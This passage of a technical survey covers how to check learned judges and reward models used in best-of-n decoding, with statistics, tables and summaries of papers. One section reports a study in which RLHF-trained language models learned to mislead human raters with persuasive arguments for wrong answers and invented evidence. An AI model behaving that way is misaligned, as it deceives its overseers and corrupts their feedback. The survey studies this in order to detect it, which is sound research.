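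The two-anchor method also gives a certificate, an upper limit on overstatement that holds with a stated probability. To calculate it, the researchers take two answers to each of several problems, compare the panel's scores with both anchors, and estimate the error variance from the differences. They then add a safety margin for the small sample. In the GSM8K test, the anchors were exact answers and a held-out reward model. The median estimated variance was 0.017, but with only 80 pairs of answers the safety margin was about 0.61. As a result, none of the 855 certificates gave a limit below the largest error the scale allowed. Shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

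### A protocol for the cross-check

A panel of learned judges is still worth using, provided the experiment keeps its jobs apart and the report doesn't treat agreement as proof. The following steps apply to a comparison between a steered and an unsteered language model:

1. Before generating any output, decide which reward models will guide or choose it and which will mark it. Markers must take no part in choosing n, λ, the reward strength or the version of the method to publish.
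2. Pick markers with different base models and different preference data, both from each other and from the guide. Check that each one is reasonably accurate on the task.
3. Have every marker score the same steered and unsteered responses to new prompts. Report wins, ties and losses for each marker separately, with intervals calculated over prompts.
4. If the markers disagree, read the responses on which they differ most. If they agree, say that the cross-check failed to refute the gain.

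The second step makes shared errors less likely but can't rule them out, since Kohli found high correlations between judges from different companies. Where human labels or exact answers exist, they can show how strongly the markers' errors correlate on the steered output itself.

Reporting each reward model's result separately is useful because an average can hide the most informative one. Suppose three reward models prefer the steered response on 61%, 58% and 47% of prompts, with no ties. If the third is the only one that wasn't trained on the same preference data as the reward model guiding decoding, its result is a reason to doubt the other two. The average of 55% would look like a modest success and hide this disagreement, and a majority vote would discard it.

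Agreement among reward models is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Suppose a method makes responses worse, and each of three reward models has a 30% chance of wrongly reporting an improvement. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong 2.7% of the time. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the responses have a fault all three models reward, and that otherwise each model errs independently 12.5% of the time. Each model is still wrong 30% of the time, but all three are now wrong together 20.2% of the time. Their errors correlate at 0.58, close to the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured for three frontier judges.

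Going from one marker to three therefore cuts the risk of a false confirmation from 30% to about 20%, and adding more markers of this kind could not bring it below 20%. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies similar reasoning to factual claims. When the risk of a shared error is high, it checks the panel's accepted claims against evidence instead of asking more judges.

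## Testing whether a judge can rank the outputs that decoding produces

Anyone choosing judges for a cross-check needs to know how accurate each one is. Developers usually publish a single figure, such as accuracy or correlation over a fixed set of test responses. A judge can score well on this measure by telling easy prompts from hard ones, or good responses from plainly bad ones. To judge decoding, it must rank similar responses to the same prompt, which is harder. Steering also produces responses unlike those in the test set.

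### Agreement about prompts and agreement about responses

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much the two abilities can differ. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and four responses to each prompt. Three came from Llama-3.3-70B, one of them under different instructions, and the fourth from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 rated each response on its own, on a scale from 0 to 100.

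Landesberg compared these ratings with "oracle" labels, scores between 0 and 1 stored with the released data. He takes the labels as given, does not say whether people or a model produced them, and acknowledges that they are only proxies for true quality. The labels therefore play the same role as a gold score.

Over all 20,000 responses, the ratings and the labels had a correlation of 0.47. Landesberg then split each score into the average for its prompt and the response's deviation from that average. The correlation between the deviations was only 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's ratings and 81% of the variance in the labels, so the overall correlation breaks down as

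overall r = r(between prompts) · √(0.74 · 0.81) + r(within prompts) · √(0.26 · 0.19)

The second term is 0.27 × 0.22, or about 0.06. The remaining 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts tend to get good responses. A judge that ranked each prompt's responses at random could still have had an overall correlation of 0.41.

Landesberg accepts overall correlation as a reasonable measure for comparing whole models across many prompts. It is less suited to comparing steered and unsteered responses to the same prompts, because each prompt's average score cancels out.

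### Recovery

To measure how useful a judge is for best-of-n, Landesberg uses recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best candidate − quality of a random choice)

Each quality is an average over prompts. A recovery of 0% means the judge does no better than chance, and 100% means it always finds the best candidate.

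In Landesberg's example, four candidates have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system has to pick at random and gets an average quality of 0.74. Two further judges, added here, show how badly the share of correctly ordered pairs can predict recovery:

| Judge's ranking, best first | Pairs in the right order | Quality of the choice | Recovery |
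|---|---|---|---|
| All four tied | None decided | 0.74 on average | 0% |
| 0.90, 0.68, 0.69, 0.70 | 3 of 6 | 0.90 | 100% |
| 0.70, 0.90, 0.69, 0.68 | 5 of 6 | 0.70 | −27% |

The last judge's one mistake involves the only difference that matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly criticises ranking accuracy, the usual measure for reward models, for treating every departure from the true reward as harmful when different errors affect optimisation differently. That paper is about training, but the table shows the same problem in best-of-4.

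GPT-5's recovery on the 5,000 prompts was 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). It picked the best candidate 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

In the normal model from earlier sections, best-of-n raises true quality by Var(q)/sd(p) · m(n), while a perfect judge would raise it by sd(q) · m(n). The ratio of these gains is sd(q)/sd(p), which is the correlation between score and quality within a prompt. Recovery should therefore equal this correlation at any n. Landesberg derives the same result, which predicts 27% recovery for GPT-5.

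Landesberg attributes the shortfall partly to ties. GPT-5 gave both responses the same rating in 67% of pairs, whereas the labels tied in 16%. On 99% of prompts, at least two candidates shared the top rating. GPT-5's ratings seem to have bunched at a few values for responses of similar quality. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different ratings, but this is probably not the main problem, because rounding a continuous score to 20 levels in a simulation lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%.

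In a test on 500 prompts, averaging five ratings of each response cut the share of prompts with a tie for the highest rating from 99% to 29%, but raised the judge's accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

### Asking for a direct comparison

A judge that has to choose between two responses can't hide behind equal ratings. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly and set the results against its separate ratings of the same responses:

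| Method | Ties | Recovery, best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

On the 3,662 pairs where the ratings tied but the labels did not, GPT-5 named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of those cases. It could therefore often tell responses apart even when their ratings were equal. Both figures would be somewhat lower for pairs of similar responses, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response.

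The advantage of comparisons did not carry over to a stricter test, where the judge compared every pair among four candidates. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2% with separate ratings and 12.3% with comparisons. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's was 79.8% and 68.6%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and the test is hardly comparable with the main one, where GPT-5's recovery was 21.0% rather than 79.8%. Even so, a method that succeeds in best-of-2 may not succeed in best-of-4.

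### How the choice of candidates changes the result

Landesberg repeated the main test with five other judges on up to 500 prompts each:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

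The within-prompt correlation is lower than the overall correlation for every judge. The overall correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as their recovery, while the within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Overall correlation was therefore good enough here for choosing between judges, but not for predicting how much of the possible gain each would achieve. GPT-5.2's large lead is hard to interpret without knowing where the labels came from, because it may be the best judge or it may resemble whatever produced them.

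Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 starts to become useful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, and gives 0.42 as the level needed for 50% recovery. These thresholds are rough. By the same calculation, 25% recovery needs a correlation of only 0.17, but GPT-5 achieved 21% with 0.27.

Including candidates that are easy to rank makes any judge look better. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful responses to the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although its ability to rank the original four did not change. Recovery was 86.7% on four-response sets from the RewardBench 2 benchmark and 31.8% on sampled solutions to mathematics problems.

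The closest match to ordinary best-of-n was a pilot with 24 prompts. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four responses to each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini chose one, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. Twenty-four prompts are too few for a precise estimate, and the reference was another learned judge. The low recovery is still plausible, because four responses from one model to the same prompt tend to be similar.

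### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Benchmark developers have tried to show that reward models with high scores give better results in use. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most categories, only one of the four responses to a prompt is correct, so guessing scores 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this test than on the original RewardBench.

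Malik and colleagues report a strong correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-n results. They note that such correlations depend on the tasks used to measure the results, which makes it hard to compare benchmarks by correlation.

Many of the incorrect responses were wrong by design. For the Focus category, a language model altered the prompts so that the answers missed the original question. For factuality, some incorrect responses came from models instructed to insert subtle errors. The top reward model on the 2025 leaderboard, from Skywork, scored 98.4% on Focus but 66.3% on instructions with exact constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter. A reward model with a high average score can therefore still be weak on the task it is needed for.

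A category called Ties comes closer to testing what decoding requires. Its questions have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups exceeds the spread among the correct answers. A reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" loses points. In best-of-n, such an arbitrary preference would raise the score without improving the output.

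Other benchmarks support a link between reward models' scores and their best-of-n performance, most clearly on tasks with checkable answers. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores produced larger gains over greedy decoding when used with a 13-billion-parameter language model on programming and mathematics problems.

The evidence is weaker for responses that have to suit a particular user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations with best-of-n results of 0.09 for two adapted benchmarks and 0.26 for its own. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, and with so few models, 0.26 can't be distinguished from no correlation. The new benchmark does much better on NDCG, which gives more weight to the top of a ranking, scoring 0.92 against 0.66 and 0.70 for the adapted benchmarks. So it may identify the best reward models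 without ordering the rest well.

The most direct test of reward models against human preferences comes from research on training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured 12 metrics across 12 domains and ran a full RLHF experiment on a crowdsourcing platform to find which metrics best predicted human preferences for the trained models. Using human preferences avoids validating one learned judge with another. The findings may not apply to decoding, because a reward model's value in training also depends on the model being trained. Malik and colleagues found that results could worsen considerably if the reward model and the language model came from different model families.

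A benchmark with a strong correlation can help in choosing a reward model, but it can't show how strongly a system can safely select outputs with it. Gui and colleagues showed that best-of-n can fail even when accuracy on pairs is high, so finding the safe limit requires results at several values of n.

### Searching for responses that a reward model misjudges

Fixed test sets contain only the mistakes their developers happened to include. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use reward-guided search to find new ones. Their method, REFORM, starts from a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. The reward model fails if it scores a new response that is still clearly good below the rejected one, or a new response that is still clearly bad above the preferred one.

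To find underrated good responses, REFORM takes a language model that already writes acceptable answers and steers it towards low rewards. At each step, it considers the five most likely next tokens and picks the one with the lowest value of

r(x, v) − α · log π(v | x)

This is the ARGS rule with the reward's sign reversed. The language model's probability for token v is π(v | x), and α sets the weight on fluency. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens if α were positive.) To find overrated bad responses, REFORM trains a second language model on reversed preferences and steers it towards high rewards.

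In one example from the search, the prompt asks how to launch a cyberattack on a financial institution. The reward model gave −1.21 to a refusal with erratic capitals and spelling, and 2.08 to the response labelled as rejected, which describes ways to carry out the attack. The data were also flawed, since the response labelled as preferred, which scored 3.28, describes an attack too.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested reward models on two public datasets about helpfulness and harm. REFORM was more effective at finding good responses that the reward models underrated than either changing the text at random or telling a language model which attributes to vary. It had no clear advantage in finding bad responses that the models overrated. It found more of these bad responses when it considered ten or more tokens per step, but the text became less readable.

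This limits its use for decoding-time alignment, where overrated bad responses matter most because best-of-n returns one whenever it has the highest score. Underrating a good response does little harm if another good candidate is available. The search also relied on learned judges, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, to decide whether the new responses were still good or bad, so a mistake they shared with the reward model would not have counted as a failure.

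A second test changes superficial features of the responses. Pathmanathan and Huang used Llama 3 70B to make test responses wordier, capitalise or misspell harmful words, or repeat harmful phrases. They then measured how much less often the reward model scored the altered preferred response above the rejected one. Like the earlier experiments with altered numbers in translations, this can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in average accuracy. But a lower score is an error only if the change leaves the response as good as before, and padding often makes it worse.

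They also retrained the reward models on the original data plus corrected failures, which they found by a search starting from 5% of the training pairs. The retrained models were more robust to the changes on average, though slightly less robust to capitalisation. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs in each dataset, these drops are about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance. Fine-tuning an existing reward model on the failures alone worked much worse, cutting accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

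A researcher could run the same search against a gold reward model before relying on it. Finding a failure would prove that the gold model has a weakness, but not that the decoding method under test ever exploits it. A search that found nothing could still have missed failures, as Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge.

### An audit at the selection strength in use

To find out whether the weaknesses matter, the audit has to use responses that the decoding method produces. For each new prompt, the auditor generates one unsteered and one steered response, with the same language model, guiding reward model and selection strength as in the experiment. Human raters or exact answers determine which response is better, and the auditor compares the judge's preference with that result. Repeating this at several strengths, such as n = 4, 16 and 64, shows whether the judge's accuracy changes as selection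 gets stronger.

A single accuracy figure can mislead even here, because a judge can score well by always preferring the steered response. In the normal example with quality and error variances of 1, that judge would be right about 83% of the time at n = 16 and 90% at n = 64, since that is how often the steered response is truly better than a fresh unsteered one.

The next table compares two markers at n = 16. Both have an error variance of 1, and the only difference is whether their errors correlate with those of the guiding reward model:

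| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on random pairs of unsteered responses | 75% | 75% |
| Right on all steered–unsteered pairs | 80% | 84% |
| Right when the steered response is better | 82% | 91% |
| Right when the unsteered response is better | 67% | 45% |
| Win rate reported for steering (true rate 83%) | 74% | 85% |

An ordinary benchmark would not distinguish the two markers, and the one with shared errors would have the higher overall accuracy on the audit pairs. The win rate it reports is also closer to the truth, but only because random error, which pulls the rate towards 50%, nearly cancels shared error, which pushes it up. The problem becomes visible on the pairs where the unsteered response is better, most of which this marker gets wrong.

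The audit should therefore report accuracy separately for pairs that steering improved and pairs that it made worse, along with the number of ties. Steering makes fewer pairs worse as n grows. With 400 prompts, the example gives about 66 worsened pairs at n = 16 and 38 at n = 64, so the standard errors for accuracy on these pairs are about 6 and 8 percentage points.

The guiding reward model has to rank the candidates themselves, so auditing it requires a different comparison. One option is to check how often it orders its two highest-scoring candidates correctly. In the normal example, this accuracy falls from 75% at n = 2 to 68% at n = 4, 63% at n = 16 and 60% at n = 64. It falls because the top two candidates are closer together in larger samples, not because the reward model has become worse.

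Recovery is easier to interpret because it stays at 71% for every n in the same example. A clear fall in recovery would mean the reward model's errors get worse among its highest-scoring responses. Recovery did not clearly fall on Landesberg's mathematics problems. It was 31.8% with four candidates and 30% in an analysis that apparently used all 32.

Recovery requires a quality label for every candidate, which is easy to get with an answer key but expensive with human raters. Once all 64 candidates for a prompt have labels, smaller samples drawn from them also give the results for n = 4 and n = 16. If labelling every candidate is too expensive, labelling only the selected response and a random one still gives the true gain, which is the numerator of recovery. Plotting the true gain against n shows where stronger selection stops helping.

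## Checking the judge against people and verifiable answers

The audit in the previous section needs a reference other than the learned judges, usually an answer key or human raters. An answer key is easy to apply, but few tasks have one. Human raters can judge almost anything, but they are expensive and sometimes accept a persuasive wrong answer.

### Best-of-n against an answer key

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation with a gold reward model, so a falling score could have meant either that the responses got worse or that the gold model misjudged them. Using an answer key instead of a gold model removes the possibility of such misjudgement. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote up to 512 responses to each problem. The OASST reward model picked one, and the experimenters checked that response's final answer against the key.

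The paper also tests a remedy called caution. A second network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the language model. It does this less accurately on unusual responses, so its error indicates how unfamiliar a response is. Caution subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward and picks the response with the highest result. The table gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

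| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased on all three sets. It also fell at large n on GSM8K with two small reward models from Skywork, which are newer than OASST. The paper claims a 15.5% improvement over the reward model's final accuracy, at n = 512, but this uses caution's best result. With both at n = 512, caution is ahead by 9.6 percentage points.

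Some of the fall may come from formatting rather than bad mathematics. The prompt required the final number to follow four hash signs, and the paper notes that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some ignore this format. The check apparently counts responses that ignore it as wrong. Many BigBench-Hard tasks offer a fixed set of options, so an accuracy of 1.7% is well below guessing and suggests that many responses had no answer the check could read. Ignoring the format is still a fault, and selection made it worse, but the fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of worse reasoning than its size suggests.

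### Why more candidates can hurt

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of an ideal system. The bound depends on two quantities, ε² and C. ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the original model's responses. C measures how well the original model covers the ideal system's responses. It is the average, over the ideal system's responses, of how many times more probable each one is under the ideal system than under the original model. If the original model answers correctly 5% of the time and the ideal system draws only from those correct answers, C is 20.

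Leaving out constant factors, and provided n is large enough relative to C, the shortfall in true reward is at most

R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √(n · ε²)

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01. All of that error could come from one response in 10,000 that deserves 0 but scores 1. Best-of-100 would return such a response about 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 about 63% of the time. A low average error on ordinary responses therefore doesn't guarantee that best-of-n will choose good responses when n is large. This is a worst case, and a real reward model's errors may be spread more evenly.

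Even with the best choice of n, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves order ε. If ε is 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and coverage.

Huang and colleagues also present a method that reaches the better rate. It gives each candidate the weight

max(0, (score − cutoff)/β)

and sets the cutoff so that the weights average 1. It then picks a response at random with probability proportional to its weight. The setting β controls how cautious the method is. With scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.33, and the probabilities are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. No response can become more than roughly R/β times as probable as before, however many candidates the system draws. Best-of-n has no such cap, since it can make a response up to n times as probable.

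In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used exact answers to measure accuracy. The table shows the percentage change from the unsteered accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with 8,192 candidates:

| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-n | GSM8K: cautious method | MATH: best-of-n | MATH: cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
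| Llama-RM | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

On GSM8K, using the OASST reward model to choose the best of 8,192 answers was worse than picking one at random, so overoptimisation is not an artefact of gold models. It isn't inevitable either, since the two largest reward models still produced large gains at the same n. Many of the differences between best-of-n and the cautious method are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the cautious method, because the table uses its best value of β but keeps n fixed for best-of-n.

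### What an answer check leaves out

These results don't show at what n overoptimisation begins in open-ended chat, where a reward model's errors may be quite different. An answer key can't settle this. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced two widely used chatbot evaluations and notes that most of their questions have no reference answer, so a rule-based check is extremely difficult to write.

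Right-or-wrong scoring may also make best-of-n look better than it is. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal if no single response is much more probable under the ideal system than under the original model. When only the final answer is scored, this condition holds if the original model is right reasonably often. Huang and colleagues expect a larger gap between the methods when quality depends on finer distinctions, such as whether a proof is correct as well as its final answer.

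A final-answer check cannot distinguish sound reasoning from faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method fails on almost every other fraction. If a reward model favours confident but faulty working, using it to select responses can make the reasoning worse without changing the measured accuracy.

### What human comparisons cost

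Human raters can assess reasoning, tone and usefulness, but detecting a small improvement takes many comparisons. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate p, the number of comparisons is about

(1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

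This assumes a different prompt for each comparison and no ties. At three minutes each, 780 comparisons take 39 hours. If each one takes ten minutes, as checking a short program might, they take 130 hours.

Repeating the study later isn't straightforward. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, notes that disagreement between annotators makes results harder to reproduce when evaluation has to run continuously. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on executives' decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that extending the comparison to newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available.

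### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A cheaper approach has a learned judge score many pairs and human raters check a few of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains why the judge's own win rate is biased. Let π be the share of pairs in which people prefer the steered response. Let a be how often the judge picks the steered response when people do, and f how often it picks it when they don't. Then

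judge's win rate = π · a + (1 − π) · f

In the previous section's example, the marker with shared errors had a = 0.91 and f = 0.55, and reported a win rate of 85% when the true rate was 83%. With the same a and f, it would report 73% for a method with a true win rate of 50%. Yet according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it by rules of thumb.

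One solution is to estimate a and f from human labels and solve for π. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly uses a small labelled set to estimate both rates, then adjusts the threshold of a significance test. Solving for π works poorly when a and f are close, because the calculation divides by their difference. In the example, a one-point error in the judge's win rate would shift the estimate of π by 2.8 points.

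Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's average error directly. Suppose the judge compares N pairs, and people and the judge both compare another h pairs chosen at random in the same way. Count a win for the steered response as 1 and a loss as 0. The estimate is

judge's average over the N pairs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) over the h pairs

In this invented example, people and the judge both compare 400 pairs:

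| | Judge prefers steered | Judge prefers unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer steered | 192 | 28 |
| People prefer unsteered | 60 | 120 |

People prefer the steered response in 55% of these pairs, and the judge scores it higher in 63%, so the correction is −8 points. If the judge scores the steered response higher in 62% of another 10,000 pairs, the corrected estimate of how often people prefer it is 54%.

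The correction removes the bias but adds noise, because it rests on only 400 pairs. A weighted version reduces the noise by multiplying the corrected estimate by w and the plain human average by 1 − w. The best weight is

w = Cov(human, judge)/((1 + h/N) · Var(judge))

which is 0.55 here. The four estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 pairs | 62.0% | 61.0% to 63.0% |
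| People alone, 400 pairs | 55.0% | 50.1% to 59.9% |
| Corrected | 54.0% | 49.4% to 58.6% |
| Corrected, with the best weight | 54.4% | 50.4% to 58.5% |

The judge's interval is by far the narrowest, but it covers only sampling error, not bias. The weighted correction is as precise as about 570 human comparisons. It also works with a gold reward model's scores instead of verdicts, since the weight adjusts for the difference in scale.

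As in the audit, the human sample has to come from the outputs under test, with separate labels for each selection strength. The method assumes that human verdicts are correct. The earlier two-anchor correction addresses a problem related to noisy human labels.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on what any such correction can save. If both verdicts are yes-or-no and the labelled pairs are a random sample, no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than

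1/(1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.31, so the 400 labels could never be worth more than about 580, even if the judge compared a billion pairs.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt's main theorem concerns judges that are no more capable than the model they evaluate. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so using the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half. They intend the theorem for tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. Larger reductions are possible when judging is much easier than answering.

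For a comparison of steered and unsteered responses, the "success rate" in the theorem is the steered system's win rate. The judge in the example agrees with people 78% of the time, which is well above a win rate of 55%, so the theorem doesn't apply. The limit based on correlation still applies. When people and the judge each prefer the steered response half the time, the correlation ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. Halving the number of labels then requires 85% agreement, and cutting it to a tenth requires 97%.

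Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for real judges. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and experts' verdicts as the truth, the limit came close to two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the limit for judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat.

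A high agreement rate does not guarantee a small bias. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of pairs can be off by up to 10 points in either direction if all its errors favour the same side. If it compares two decoding methods, it could overrate one by 10 points and underrate the other by 10, so it could rank them in the wrong order unless they truly differ by more than 20 points.

### When people accept wrong answers

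Human ratings exposed failures in translation and detoxification that learned judges had missed. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to exploit those mistakes.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, 34 on average. The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They did not know which model had written an output.

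Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, but the raters approved more of the outputs:

| Source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: public votes on chatbots | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions: ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs: the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

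A study that treated these raters' judgments as ground truth would have confirmed an improvement that the answer keys do not support. Prediction-powered inference would not have helped, because it corrects the judge's scores towards the raters'.

The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and backed them with invented or selectively quoted evidence. Their programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that raters wrote themselves. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

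The readers were unreliable even before training. They got more than 40% of the questions wrong, when guessing would give 50%, so three minutes was probably too short for passages of about 5,000 tokens. The programming experiment used no human feedback in training, only simple tests chosen to imitate how raters check programs. The language models had about 7 billion parameters. The study didn't test best-of-n, which would presumably favour the same persuasive errors if it used the same reward, though less strongly at moderate n.

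On the programs, two raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with correctness. The raters were therefore making some of the same mistakes, so high agreement among human raters does not prove accuracy, just as it does not among reward models.

### Preference or correctness

Whether to check the judge against human preferences or verifiable answers depends on what the decoding method is supposed to improve. People's preferences determine what tone is right for a condolence letter, but a preference for the wrong dosage or date is a mistake. Many requests involve both style and facts, so an evaluation of general chat should measure factual accuracy separately from preference. Otherwise, the win rate can rise because the style improved even though the facts got worse.

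The contrast is partly between quick and careful judgement. The answer key for the passage questions also came from people, with three to five per question and no time limit. Raters with enough time and access to sources come closer to the considered preferences that a gold score is meant to represent, but each verdict costs more.

An evaluator can collect quick ratings for many pairs and careful ones for a random subset, then apply the same correction with the quick raters in the judge's place. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit also applies here. If a majority of crowdworkers is less accurate than the model under test, even unlimited crowdworker ratings can save at most half of the expert labels.
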